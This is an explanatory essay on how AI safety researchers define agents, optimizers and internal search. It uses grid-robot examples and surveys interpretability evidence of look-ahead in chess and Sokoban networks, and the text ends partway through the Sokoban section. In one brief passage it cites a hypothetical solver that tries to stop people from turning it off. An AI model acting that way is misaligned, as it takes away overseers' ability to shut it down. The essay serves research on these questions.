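# Search, world models, utility functions and the intentional stance: four tests of whether a system is an agent

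## What are the four questions, and what do they ask about?

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something. A person is the usual example. A bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle by staying where it is, is the usual example of a thing that does a job without being an agent. Between the two lie thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs, and there the word gives little guidance. Theorists of agency have therefore tried to replace the single question "is it an agent?" with narrower ones. Four of these recur:

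1. Does the system search through a list of candidate answers?
2. Does it hold an explicit model of the world?
3. Can one model it as having a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that its choices maximise their expected value?
4. Does it help, in predicting the system, to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires? The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting the intentional stance.

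The four questions appear in *Comparison of terms related to agency*, an unfinished working list on Issa Rice's public wiki, Issawiki. The page opens with a table of eight terms, including "agent", "optimizer", "consequentialist" and "goal-directed". A second column, for their opposites, is empty except for one guess with a question mark. The page then lists 18 entries under "parameters to check for", though the last two are only a pointer to further definitions and a quotation. Besides the four questions, the entries cover whether the system hits a small target in a large space of possibilities, whether some optimisation process produced it, and how well it keeps working when its surroundings change. The page then gives 21 examples to try the parameters on, from humans and natural selection to a plant, a rocket's targeting system and an agent that always twitches. Rice doesn't score the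 examples or say which of them are agents.

Rice briefly explains two of the four questions. An explicit model is one that has counterfactuals, meaning that the system can represent what would happen if it did something other than what it will do. A stored photograph of a room is not a model in this sense, because the system could not work out from the photograph alone how the room would look after it moved the chair. The intentional stance applies if modelling the system as having intentions is useful for predicting what it will do. This is a modest standard, since a system can meet it whether or not it really has intentions.

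### Why anyone needed a list

The list is part of a debate in AI safety research that ran from 2018 to 2020. A companion page, Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion*, records the questions that were open at the time: whether the first artificial general intelligence would be goal-directed, whether utility maximisers are goal-directed, and which of intelligence, coherence, goal-directedness and expected utility maximisation imply which others. Participants could not settle the last question while they used these terms to mean different things.

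"Goal-directed" had no definition. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that an intelligent system need not be goal-directed, and openly relied on "fuzzy intuitions" about which systems are. "Optimizer" had too many definitions. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, distinguished systems that run an optimisation algorithm from systems that push their environment in a certain direction. Skalse's example of the first without the second is a linear program solver, which finds the best solution to a problem stated in linear equations and inequalities. If its output is connected to an environment in an arbitrary way, there is no reason to expect the environment to move in any particular direction. The example of the second without the first is a simple reinforcement learner, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked. It comes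 to push its environment steadily in one direction but runs no optimisation algorithm internally. Skalse objected that some arguments about AI risk move from the first sense to the second without explaining the step. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, drew a similar distinction between systems that try out options and systems that steer along a single path.

The disagreement over "agent" was even plainer. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, count a heater's thermostat as an agent because it senses the world, acts, and has preferences embedded in it, even if it arguably does not know them. Shimi and colleagues (2021), in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, describe a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that seems to exclude the thermostat, because under it, a system that merely satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a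 model of agency. The disagreement is much older than 2018. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", as quoted by Bent (2025) in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*.

### One robot, four builds

A small example illustrates what the four questions ask about. A robot on a five-by-five grid of floor squares starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach a charger in the top-right corner. The robot's environment is the floor and whatever stands on it. Before each move, sensors report the positions of the robot, the charger and any blocked squares. The robot then moves one square up, down, left or right.

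The robot's policy is the rule that takes everything the robot has observed so far and returns its next move. Two robots that would make the same move after every possible sequence of observations have the same policy, whatever goes on inside them.

An engineer could build this robot in at least four ways. The crudest is to program a fixed route of four moves right and then four up, which the robot follows regardless of its sensor readings.

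Another is to store a table in which someone has written down a move for every possible sequence of sensor readings. The robot looks up the sequence it has received and makes the listed move. A system that stores a ready-made response for every possible input history and computes nothing else is called a lookup table. Philosophers find lookup tables useful, but they are usually too large for engineers to build. Even without obstacles, a single reading of the robot's sensors can take 25 × 25 = 625 values, so a table that covers every sequence of eight readings needs 625⁸ entries, about 2 × 10²², for the eighth move alone.

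The engineer could also install a feedback rule. If the charger is to its left or right, the robot moves in that direction. Once it is in the charger's column, it moves up or down toward the charger in the same way. The robot doesn't compare alternative moves or store anything in memory.

The last robot is a planner. It keeps a map of the floor, which it updates from its sensors. Before it moves, it generates candidate routes on the map, scores each one, and takes the best. Its scoring rule is its objective function, which here gives better scores to routes that reach the charger in fewer moves. On an empty floor, seventy routes tie at eight moves, so the engineer has the planner break ties by choosing the route that turns right soonest.

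On the empty floor, all four robots drive four squares right and four squares up, so someone watching could not tell them apart even after a hundred runs. If the charger is moved to the top-left corner, the fixed-route robot still drives to the old place, while the feedback robot and the planner go straight up and arrive in four moves. If the charger stays in its original place but the third square of the bottom row is blocked, the feedback robot moves right once and then pushes against the obstacle forever, because the charger is still to its right. The planner goes up a row after its first move and arrives in eight moves, as before.

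The table robot's behavior depends on its entries. Suppose its author filled them in by copying the planner's move for every possible history. The two robots then have the same policy, so they behave identically on every floor they could meet. The feedback rule matched the planner only while nothing stood in its way. The fixed route matched it only while its path was clear and the charger stayed in the top-right corner.

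### Structure and behaviour

The first two questions are structural, since they concern the process inside a system. Of the four robots, only the planner searches through candidate routes, and only the planner has a model it could use to work out where a different move would lead. The copied table has neither, although its author needed both to fill it in. The other two questions are behavioural, since they concern how one can describe or predict what a system does. Their answers are the same for the planner and the copied table, because any utility function that fits the choices of one fits the choices of the other, and treating either as something that wants to reach the charger yields the same predictions.

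Mathematics has a close parallel. *Behavior versus structure*, an introductory note on agent foundations research, points out that a function is a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs, which don't specify how the outputs are computed. *x* + *x* and 2*x* are the same function, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Infinitely many algorithms compute any computable function, and properties such as program length belong to the algorithm rather than to the function. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) draws the same distinction for automata, simple abstract machines that step from state to state. A deterministic machine that emulates a non-deterministic one is non-deterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism.

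Rice's list also includes a stricter question than the one about utility functions: can the system be modeled as having a utility function and selecting the action that scores highest? According to a note, this leaves open how the system selects the action, which might be by search or by something closer to control.

The two kinds of question call for different evidence. Answering a structural question requires either examining the system's internals or finding an argument that its behaviour could not have come about any other way. A behavioural question can be answered by observation, but nobody ever observes a whole policy, and a hundred runs on one floor show only a tiny part of it. *Behavior versus structure* concludes from this that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure does imply behaviour that generalises. The fixed-route robot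 supports the first claim. The second holds only to the extent that the parts of the structure are sound, because a planner with a broken obstacle sensor and an out-of-date map will drive into the blocked square just as the feedback robot does. Whether behaviour that succeeds across enough different situations requires a particular structure is a harder problem.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of question should decide whether a system is an agent. One definition of "optimizer", which Demski quotes but considers too narrow, depends on a system's "internal structure" and explicitly not on its input-output behaviour. Dennett takes the opposite view. As Shimi and colleagues read him, a system's internals don't matter as long as the intentional stance works well enough, and he was willing to apply it to thermostats, which do no search. They conclude that neither goal-directedness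 nor internal search can be a special case of the other unless one discards half the literature. Poole and Mackworth treat whether an agent has purposes as "a modeling assumption". For some applications it is useful to model a drug-sniffing dog as having purposes, while for others a dog may be just part of the environment.

This division is still used, although the debate that produced it is over. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, sort tests for goals into behavioural and mechanistic ones and doubt that either kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more hopeful and proposes using interventions to test whether a system has mechanisms that store goals or only appears to have goals.

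All four questions can have answers that are a matter of degree. A planner might score all seventy of the shortest routes or only three. Its map might cover the whole floor or just the squares within two moves. Shah showed that for any policy, some utility function fits it, so learning that one exists tells us very little, and it is more useful to ask how simple the function is. For the intentional stance, the question is how much better it predicts than the alternatives do. Shimi and colleagues think goal-directedness is probably not usefully treated as binary, and they leave open whether it forms a continuum or a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, it is not obvious whether a robot that searches widely on a poor map is more of an agent than one that searches briefly on a perfect map. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working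 paper, also recommends thinking of agency as several dimensions, each more or less developed.

### A rival checklist

Bent also grades systems along several dimensions, but sets an entrance requirement first. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three conditions:

- It has an active and measurable impact on its environment, through actions that alter the environment meaningfully and persistently.
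- Its behaviour is goal-directed, which for Bent means that it pursues objectives by multi-step planning and execution, with goals that adapt to the environment.
- It has state awareness: it keeps and updates some representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems fail. Systems that pass receive a grade (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. An ordinary vacuum-cleaning robot passes. Bent rates it threshold for interaction and goals and intermediate for coherence and autonomy, with learning as its weakest dimension.

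Unlike Rice's list, this checklist gives a verdict on whether a system is an agent, and it combines questions about behaviour and structure to do so. An outside observer can measure a system's impact on the environment, but whether it plans and stores a representation depends on its internal structure. The feedback robot fails the structural tests because it is purely reactive, even though it reaches the charger whenever the way is clear. The copied table doesn't plan either, so it should fail where the planner passes, though no one could explain the difference by observing their behaviour alone.

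The conditions are also hard to apply as worded. Bent asks for adaptive goals "rather than having fixed optimization targets". Read strictly, this would disqualify the planner, whose objective function never changes, and any chess program that only tries to win. But the vacuum cleaner qualifies with a single cleaning objective, so Bent must intend a looser reading, in which adapting the route is enough. It is similarly unclear whether any of the four grid robots meets the condition on impact, since parking on a charger changes very little.

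## What counts as searching through candidate answers?

Of the four grid robots, only the planner clearly searches. Other systems are harder to judge. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an early attempt to say what optimizers have in common, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits within a space of possibilities. This approach shaped much of the later debate, but it leaves out the system's inner workings.

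### The size of the target

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. Take the outcome the system achieved and count every outcome that ranks at least as high. If *n* of the *N* possible outcomes do, the system's optimization power in bits is

log₂(*N* / *n*).

A system that achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, where each bit represents halving the set of outcomes once. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

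The grid robots have a score too. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and on the empty floor 70 of them end at the charger. A robot that arrives in eight moves has hit a target of about one in 936, which gives it a score of 9.9 bits. All four robots get this score, although only the planner searched. The score depends only on the outcome and the set of alternatives, so it can't be used to tell how a robot found its route.

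One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure ignores the number of trials a process needs. Yudkowsky had replied to a similar complaint that he was measuring improbability, not effort, since a problem that defeats one mind is trivial for another. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the difference with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but their scores are vastly different.

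The score also depends on what would have happened by default. If the robot's motors can only drive right or up, there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight moves, and the same arrival scores 1.9 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with the probability of doing at least this well under some default distribution. Someone still has to choose that distribution, which one commenter thought was basically the entire problem.

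Yudkowsky also held that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimization process. Another commenter showed that this needs an extra assumption. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### Selection and control

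Demski's *Selection vs Control* starts from Yudkowsky's picture and looks at what the "space of possibilities" consists of. His standard case of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, many times over, before it outputs one answer. His standard case of control is a heat-seeking missile, which must turn sensor readings into steering as it flies. They differ on several points:

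| | Selection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The process can construct any candidate in the space, and usually constructs many | The controller follows one path, and the alternatives stay hypothetical |
| Feedback | Each candidate gets a direct evaluation, though this may be expensive | Partial feedback arrives on the way, and the full result only when it is too late to change |
| Earlier choices | Looking at one candidate doesn't make another better or worse | Each move can change how good later moves are, or which ones remain possible |
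| What matters | Only the final output (offline) | Every step (online) |

This explains why the default distribution was so awkward to specify for the robots. An observer can inspect a selection process's space of candidates and scoring rule, and compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. For a controller, the observer has to supply the alternatives and perhaps the goal as well.

Many systems do both. The planner selects a route on its map, but it is a controller when it moves across the floor, because it cannot take back a move. Demski's example is a chess program, which considers huge numbers of moves but has only one game to play them in. He thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. A search can also contain a controller. A clever search algorithm has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, which is a control problem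 because every evaluation uses computing time that it can't recover.

None of the points in the table works as a definition, as Demski shows. Feedback, for example, fits only some cases. If evaluating a candidate takes no resources, a system can check them all, and if it takes infinite resources, the system can only make one attempt, which is pure control. But game-tree search relies on approximate scores for moves, and Demski still counts it as selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer has perfect feedback but doesn't search any more than an ordinary one does.

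The test of whether earlier choices change the results of later ones fails on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling one lever doesn't change what any machine will pay later, so by this test the gambler is selecting. But Demski classes this as control because every pull matters. Each one wins or loses real money, and the gambler has to weigh trying an uncertain machine against staying with the best one so far.

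That leaves the contrast between offline and online, which Demski calls the best definition so far. His own counterexample is natural selection, which he considers obviously a selection process even though it looks much more like an online algorithm. A commenter went further, saying that natural selection fits most of the listed criteria poorly, because it can only modify organisms that already exist, and the organisms it has produced are a large part of the environment that determines which new ones survive.

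Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object, though he says he is probably still confused about the whole issue. We can treat a neural network's training algorithm as a controller by looking at it from outside and asking how its single output will fare in the world. We can also look inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans, or postulate them where there are none. Both approaches are useful for analyzing a game-playing program.

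If he is right, whether a system "is" a selector depends on how one analyzes it. The structural question still has an answer, because whether the planner's processor constructs and scores seventy routes is a fact about the processor under any analysis.

### The bottle cap and the 2019 definition

The best-known definition in this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It counts a system as an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for ones that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms qualify, and so do learning algorithms, which search through the possible settings of a neural network. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching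 and the cap itself runs no search.

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By this test, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. Filan thinks the cap plainly isn't optimizing for this.

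Filan admitted that the cap was not a very compelling example, since Yudkowsky's approach can exclude it because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer". So he added another example, his liver. It is complicated and hard to describe, and without it he would be dead and have no income. It is also hard to imagine the liver behaving differently in a way that would make him much richer, if the rest of his body stayed the same. But his liver is not optimizing his bank balance. One reader suggested that such things are at least downstream of an optimizer. Filan replied that, under the definition offered, the Earth's crust would be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

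The test also fails in the opposite direction, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He borrowed a kind of thought experiment from philosophy about moral responsibility, in which a person does something of her own accord, but a backup mechanism would have made her do it if she hadn't. Similarly, suppose the planner on the grid has a dormant copy that takes over if the original fails. Removing the original then makes no difference to when the robot reaches the charger, so by the test the original isn't optimizing for the charger, even though it generates and scores every route.

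Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's source code without running the program, because one reason to detect an optimizer is to avoid running it unknowingly. For instance, he could tell that gradient ascent is an optimization algorithm because each step improves the objective a little. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed an adequate definition of this kind. The 2019 paper came closest, but it also says there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer.

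Hubinger defended the structural approach in a conversation with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Filan suggested that it might be easier to start with behaviour, since training selects networks mostly for what they do. Hubinger replied that a network with an internal objective and a network with a bag of heuristics can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. We need to know what an optimizer looks like inside, and how simple it is, to estimate which kind of network training will produce. This is a good reason to want a structural definition, but it doesn't show that the paper's definition is the right one.

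The phrase "explicitly represented" is also hard to apply, because a part's label may not match what the part does. Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable named `my_utility`, which holds the length of the path, and a function named `my_maximizer`, which minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, although its labels suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger concluded that its objective is the negative of the labelled one. An explicit objective is therefore whatever comparison decides between candidates, and finding it requires understanding the mechanism.

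Demski objects that the definition leaves out powerful controllers. A missile might track its target in a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula. It would have a model and an objective within that model, but it would not count as an optimizer because it does not search. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" before they start to search.

One of the paper's authors replied that the choice rested on an intuition that, given an unfamiliar input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. He had "fairly low confidence" in this. He added that behaviour is ultimately what causes harm, and that he and his co-authors had tried without success to find a good definition based on behaviour alone. The paper says in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to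 have a coherent objective.

The disagreement is about how much a system can do without search. The same author would be surprised if formulas alone could fly a missile that has to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. Demski found this possible but very unclear. He asked whether a system is searching when it runs a fairly complex algorithm, such as a fast Fourier transform (a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies). The claim that sophisticated behaviour needs search is hard to test without a definition of "search" that settles such cases.

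### Searching the map and searching the territory

A search can also be either among things in the world or among representations of them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew this distinction in 2021 using the example of a pile of rocks. Suppose we want to find the rock closest in weight to a reference rock. We can compare each rock with the reference on a balance, which is search in the territory. Or we can weigh every rock once, record the weights in a spreadsheet and look for the closest number, which is search in the map. The spreadsheet takes work to prepare, but we can then use it to find the heaviest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight, without touching the pile again. It only helps with properties that can be worked out from the recorded data, so a list of weights can't be used to find the most beautiful rock.

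Search in the territory is different from control, though it often looks like it. Someone who weighs the candidates in the pile on a balance tries many of them, gets direct feedback on each and leaves the others unchanged. This is selection by Demski's criteria, and it happens entirely in the world.

When a controller searches on a map, a plan that succeeds on the map can still fail in the world. If the map is out of date, the planner may find a route worth 9.9 bits on the map and never arrive. Demski says that mixing up selection and control annoys him partly because it looks to him like confusing the map with the territory.

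Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* makes a similar distinction between running an optimization algorithm and pushing the environment in some direction. Some readers objected that any program running on a computer already optimizes its environment, because the computer is part of the physical world. Skalse answered by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may well be the better solver, so the distinction does not depend on power.

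Another reply was that the difference lies in what the problem is about. A SAT solver searches for a way to make a logical formula true, and normally the formula has nothing to do with the solver's surroundings. But suppose somebody encoded the workings of the world in a formula and asked a very powerful solver for actions that would achieve a goal. If something then carried out those actions, the solver would begin to look like an optimizer in both senses, even though its algorithm had not changed. So whether a system that searches is an agent also depends on what the candidates represent and whether anything acts on the result.

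### Cases at the boundary

The simplest borderline case is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. Demski calls it the most basic form of selection and notes that it can't optimize much, because it gets only one pass. A sieve in a sense tests each stone against its mesh, but it generates no candidates and doesn't rank the stones that fall through. If a sieve counts as searching, so does any barrier that blocks some things and lets others through, such as a low doorway.

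Gauss-Jordan elimination is harder to classify. It solves systems of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them until each unknown is isolated. Given *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2, adding the equations yields 2*x* = 12, so *x* is 6 and *y* is 4. A crude search over whole numbers from 0 to 10 would have 121 pairs to test, while elimination tests none. Similarly, one can minimize (*x* − 3)² by setting its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), to zero, which gives *x* = 3. Some researchers call both methods search because the problems they solve could be posed as searches, while others find the word strange for a procedure that never considers a wrong answer.

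Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, lies between these shortcuts and brute force. It starts from one setting of the network's parameters, calculates the direction in which the error falls most steeply, takes a small step that way and repeats. It passes through a long series of candidates, using an explicit objective to choose each one, but it never lists alternatives to compare. In its plainest form, it needs only the slope of the error, not its size. Demski counts it as selection restricted to small changes. A definition of search that excluded gradient descent would exclude the process to which Hubinger and colleagues compare their learned optimizers.

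A mathematician guided by intuition may write a proof one line at a time. Suppose the proof has twenty lines, each line had a hundred plausible continuations, and only one sequence of lines works. The proof is then one of 100²⁰ possible sequences, which amounts to about 133 bits of optimization power, even though the mathematician wrote down no alternatives. Perhaps the mathematician's brain discarded alternatives before they became conscious, in which case there was a search, over lines if not over whole proofs. Or perhaps, after years of practice, the right line came to mind straight away.

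That last possibility is common in machine learning, where it is called amortised optimization. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, borrows a distinction from statistics between a direct optimizer, which searches for the best answer to the current case, and an amortised one, which has learned a mapping from inputs to answers. An amortised chess player looks at a position and produces a move in a single pass, because it or something else did the heavy computation during training. The extreme case is the table robot with moves copied from the planner, where all the searching took place before the robot was switched on. Direct optimizers nearly match the 2019 definition of an optimizer, while amortised ones fall outside it. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that a model which learns the correct output for each input separately will never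 be an optimizer.

Whether it pays to search in advance or on the spot depends on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose there are *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can apply *P* bits of optimization power in total. Building a system that can itself apply *x* bits of search to each task uses up *f*(*x*) of these, and the remainder goes into tuning the system, spread evenly over all *N* tasks. Each task then benefits from

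(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and training favours the *x* that makes this largest. Say, to choose a number, that each extra bit of search ability costs 20 bits of training. With 5 kinds of task, the extra bit takes 4 bits of tuning away from each task and gives back 1, so it is better to store answers. With 100 kinds, it takes away only 0.2 and gives back 1, so it is better to search. The paper's authors acknowledge that the assumptions are questionable, and real tasks do overlap. Still, the model fits some familiar facts. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, while the strongest programs for chess and Go in 2019 searched during play.

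Those programs also had learned heuristics, so they were not purely direct. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the Conjecture post, points out that a learned function can tell a planner which branches to ignore, as in the Go program AlphaGo, and that the planner's results can serve as training data for the learned function. After enough rounds, the learned function will produce much of what the system once found by search. Yudkowsky had noticed a related shift of viewpoint in 2008. For the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, the optimization was done once, but Deep Blue had to optimize anew in every game.

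### Which readings survive

The strictest usable definition of search is enumeration, in which the system constructs complete candidates, scores each of them and takes the best. The grid planner does this. The definition is easy to state, and evidence that a system meets it would be easy to recognise, but it limits search to one inefficient method. Much of the progress in search algorithms has come from finding ways to avoid evaluating most candidates.

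A broader reading does not require a complete list of candidates. It counts any process that works through several candidates and uses an objective to decide which to keep or where to go next. This includes gradient descent, game-tree search and simulated annealing, but excludes elimination, the feedback robot and the table. It is roughly what Demski calls selection, and it is the most natural reading of the 2019 definition. Whether it covers systems that consider very few candidates, or parts of candidates, is unclear.

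The broadest definition of search doesn't require candidates at all. It counts any process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a solution that scores well, however it finds that solution. Critics object that this covers every way of solving a problem, including lookup tables. Defenders reply that requiring a wide class rules out methods that work on only a few problems. Gaussian elimination can solve any solvable system of linear equations but can't plan a route, so whether it counts as search depends on how wide the class must be.

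The practical test for this reading is to give the system a new goal. If we change the planner's scoring rule to favour routes that touch every corner, the same machinery will produce such routes immediately. The feedback robot can follow the charger to a new place, but it has no setting that would make it touch every corner. The copied table's author would have to fill it in again using a planner.

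People fit the broad reading of search much better than the strict one. When they solve hard problems, they evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and spend most of their effort on subproblems, analogies and abstractions. That is very little enumeration, but no other system in these examples can take up such a variety of new goals. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that he spends much of his life on autopilot, jumping at loud noises or following his calendar, and asked whether he was an optimizer. Hubinger thought that people clearly search and plan at least some of the time, if only to revise their habits, but he would not have chosen them as his central example.

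## How can one tell whether a trained network searches internally?

The engineer who built the grid planner can point to the code that generates and scores routes, but nobody wrote such code for a trained neural network. Whatever procedure the network follows is encoded in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted, so researchers who suspect that it searches have to look for the search there.

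On the broader reading of search, which requires candidates but not a complete list of them, they need evidence of three things:

- The network represents several candidates.
- Something inside it varies with how good each candidate is, which amounts to an evaluation.
- What the network does depends on that evaluation.

An image classifier fits a loose reading of these marks, since it scores a thousand labels and outputs the highest, but few people would call that a search. So the network must construct the candidates, such as routes or lines of play, and the evaluation must reflect where they lead.

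### Probes, patching and ablation

When a network processes an input, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Researchers can record these intermediate numbers, called activations, or overwrite them and see how the output changes.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given feature from a network's activations. If the grid planner were a trained network, a probe might use its activations before the first move to predict the planner's fourth move. Success would suggest that the activations contain information about that move. But the probe might have learned to compute the move itself, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and check how much worse it does. Even if it does much worse, this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

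Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held at a particular place in it. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a floor with and without a blocked square. They then rerun it on the first input, replacing the activations at one place with those from the second run. If the output changes, it depends on something held there. Ablation is a cruder test that removes part of the network's activity, usually by setting it to zero, to see what stops working. Damage almost anywhere can make a network perform worse, so the result means little without a comparison to similar damage elsewhere.

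A network can pass all these tests for a future move without searching. The fixed-route robot, for example, keeps its eight moves in memory. A probe could read the eighth move perfectly, and overwriting that move would change where the robot stops, but the robot never had a second route to compare with the first. To show that a network searches, researchers also have to find the options it rejected.

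### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a hand-written tree search, which explores where they lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. It processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network learned by imitating the results of tree search, so it is an amortised optimizer. Jenner and colleagues asked whether it had also learned to look ahead, or had learned only a large collection of rules of thumb.

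The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a smaller version of it does not. They wanted hard puzzles because a player can judge easy positions without looking ahead. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The network stores information separately for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that disrupted the network's answer but hardly affected the smaller version's. They then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive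 of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Ablation provided a second line of evidence. The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting the other 4,095 connections in the same head had a much smaller effect.

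Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents its own later move and uses it to choose the first. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. They also do not claim that it looks ahead in ordinary positions, because they picked puzzles where it was most likely to do so.

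Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions for the test. In each, the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and both moves led to a clear continuation. Call the two lines A and B. Patching the landing square of B's first move made the network more likely to play A, as expected, because the probabilities must add up to one. But patching the landing square of B's *third* move often had the same effect. The network seems to hold both lines, and its preference for A seems to depend partly on what it has stored about how B continues.

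This is the best evidence that Leela's network has several candidates and some evaluation of them, but it is still thin. The effects are smaller than with a single line, and Cruz shows patching results for four groups of puzzles, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each. Cruz also says that the study can't settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned a separate pattern for each kind of attack might recognise two at once and add up the signs in favour of each.

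Cruz also looked for later moves and found traces of the fifth and even the seventh, which is the player's fourth move. The seventh is close to the limit, since a probe finds it only slightly more easily than in a random network. The attention head that carries information back from the third move does the same for later moves in some positions, so the mechanism isn't tied to one distance. But the head's importance varies with which moves land on the same square and whether checkmate is near, whereas a hand-written tree search would apply one procedure to all of these positions.

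Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that the network will play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would have made if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move but the final layer did not. They studied 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. When they repeated the 2024 tests on these puzzles, look-ahead appeared to work much as usual. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

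Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which is strong evidence that the preference matters. But the shift did more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Less cautious play helps with puzzles in general, because they often reward a sacrifice.

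Besides suggesting moves, the network can estimate the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues had it evaluate the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move more highly, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have chosen correctly. The network therefore does not simply choose the move favoured by its best available evaluation. Look-ahead makes a move more likely to be chosen, but other habits can outweigh it. When the tree search is switched back on and has enough time, the engine solves the forgotten puzzles.

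### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that learned to play the game well by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move. The network has a memory laid out like the board and updates this memory several times before each move. It solves more levels if it gets extra updates before its first move, as one would expect of a system that plans.

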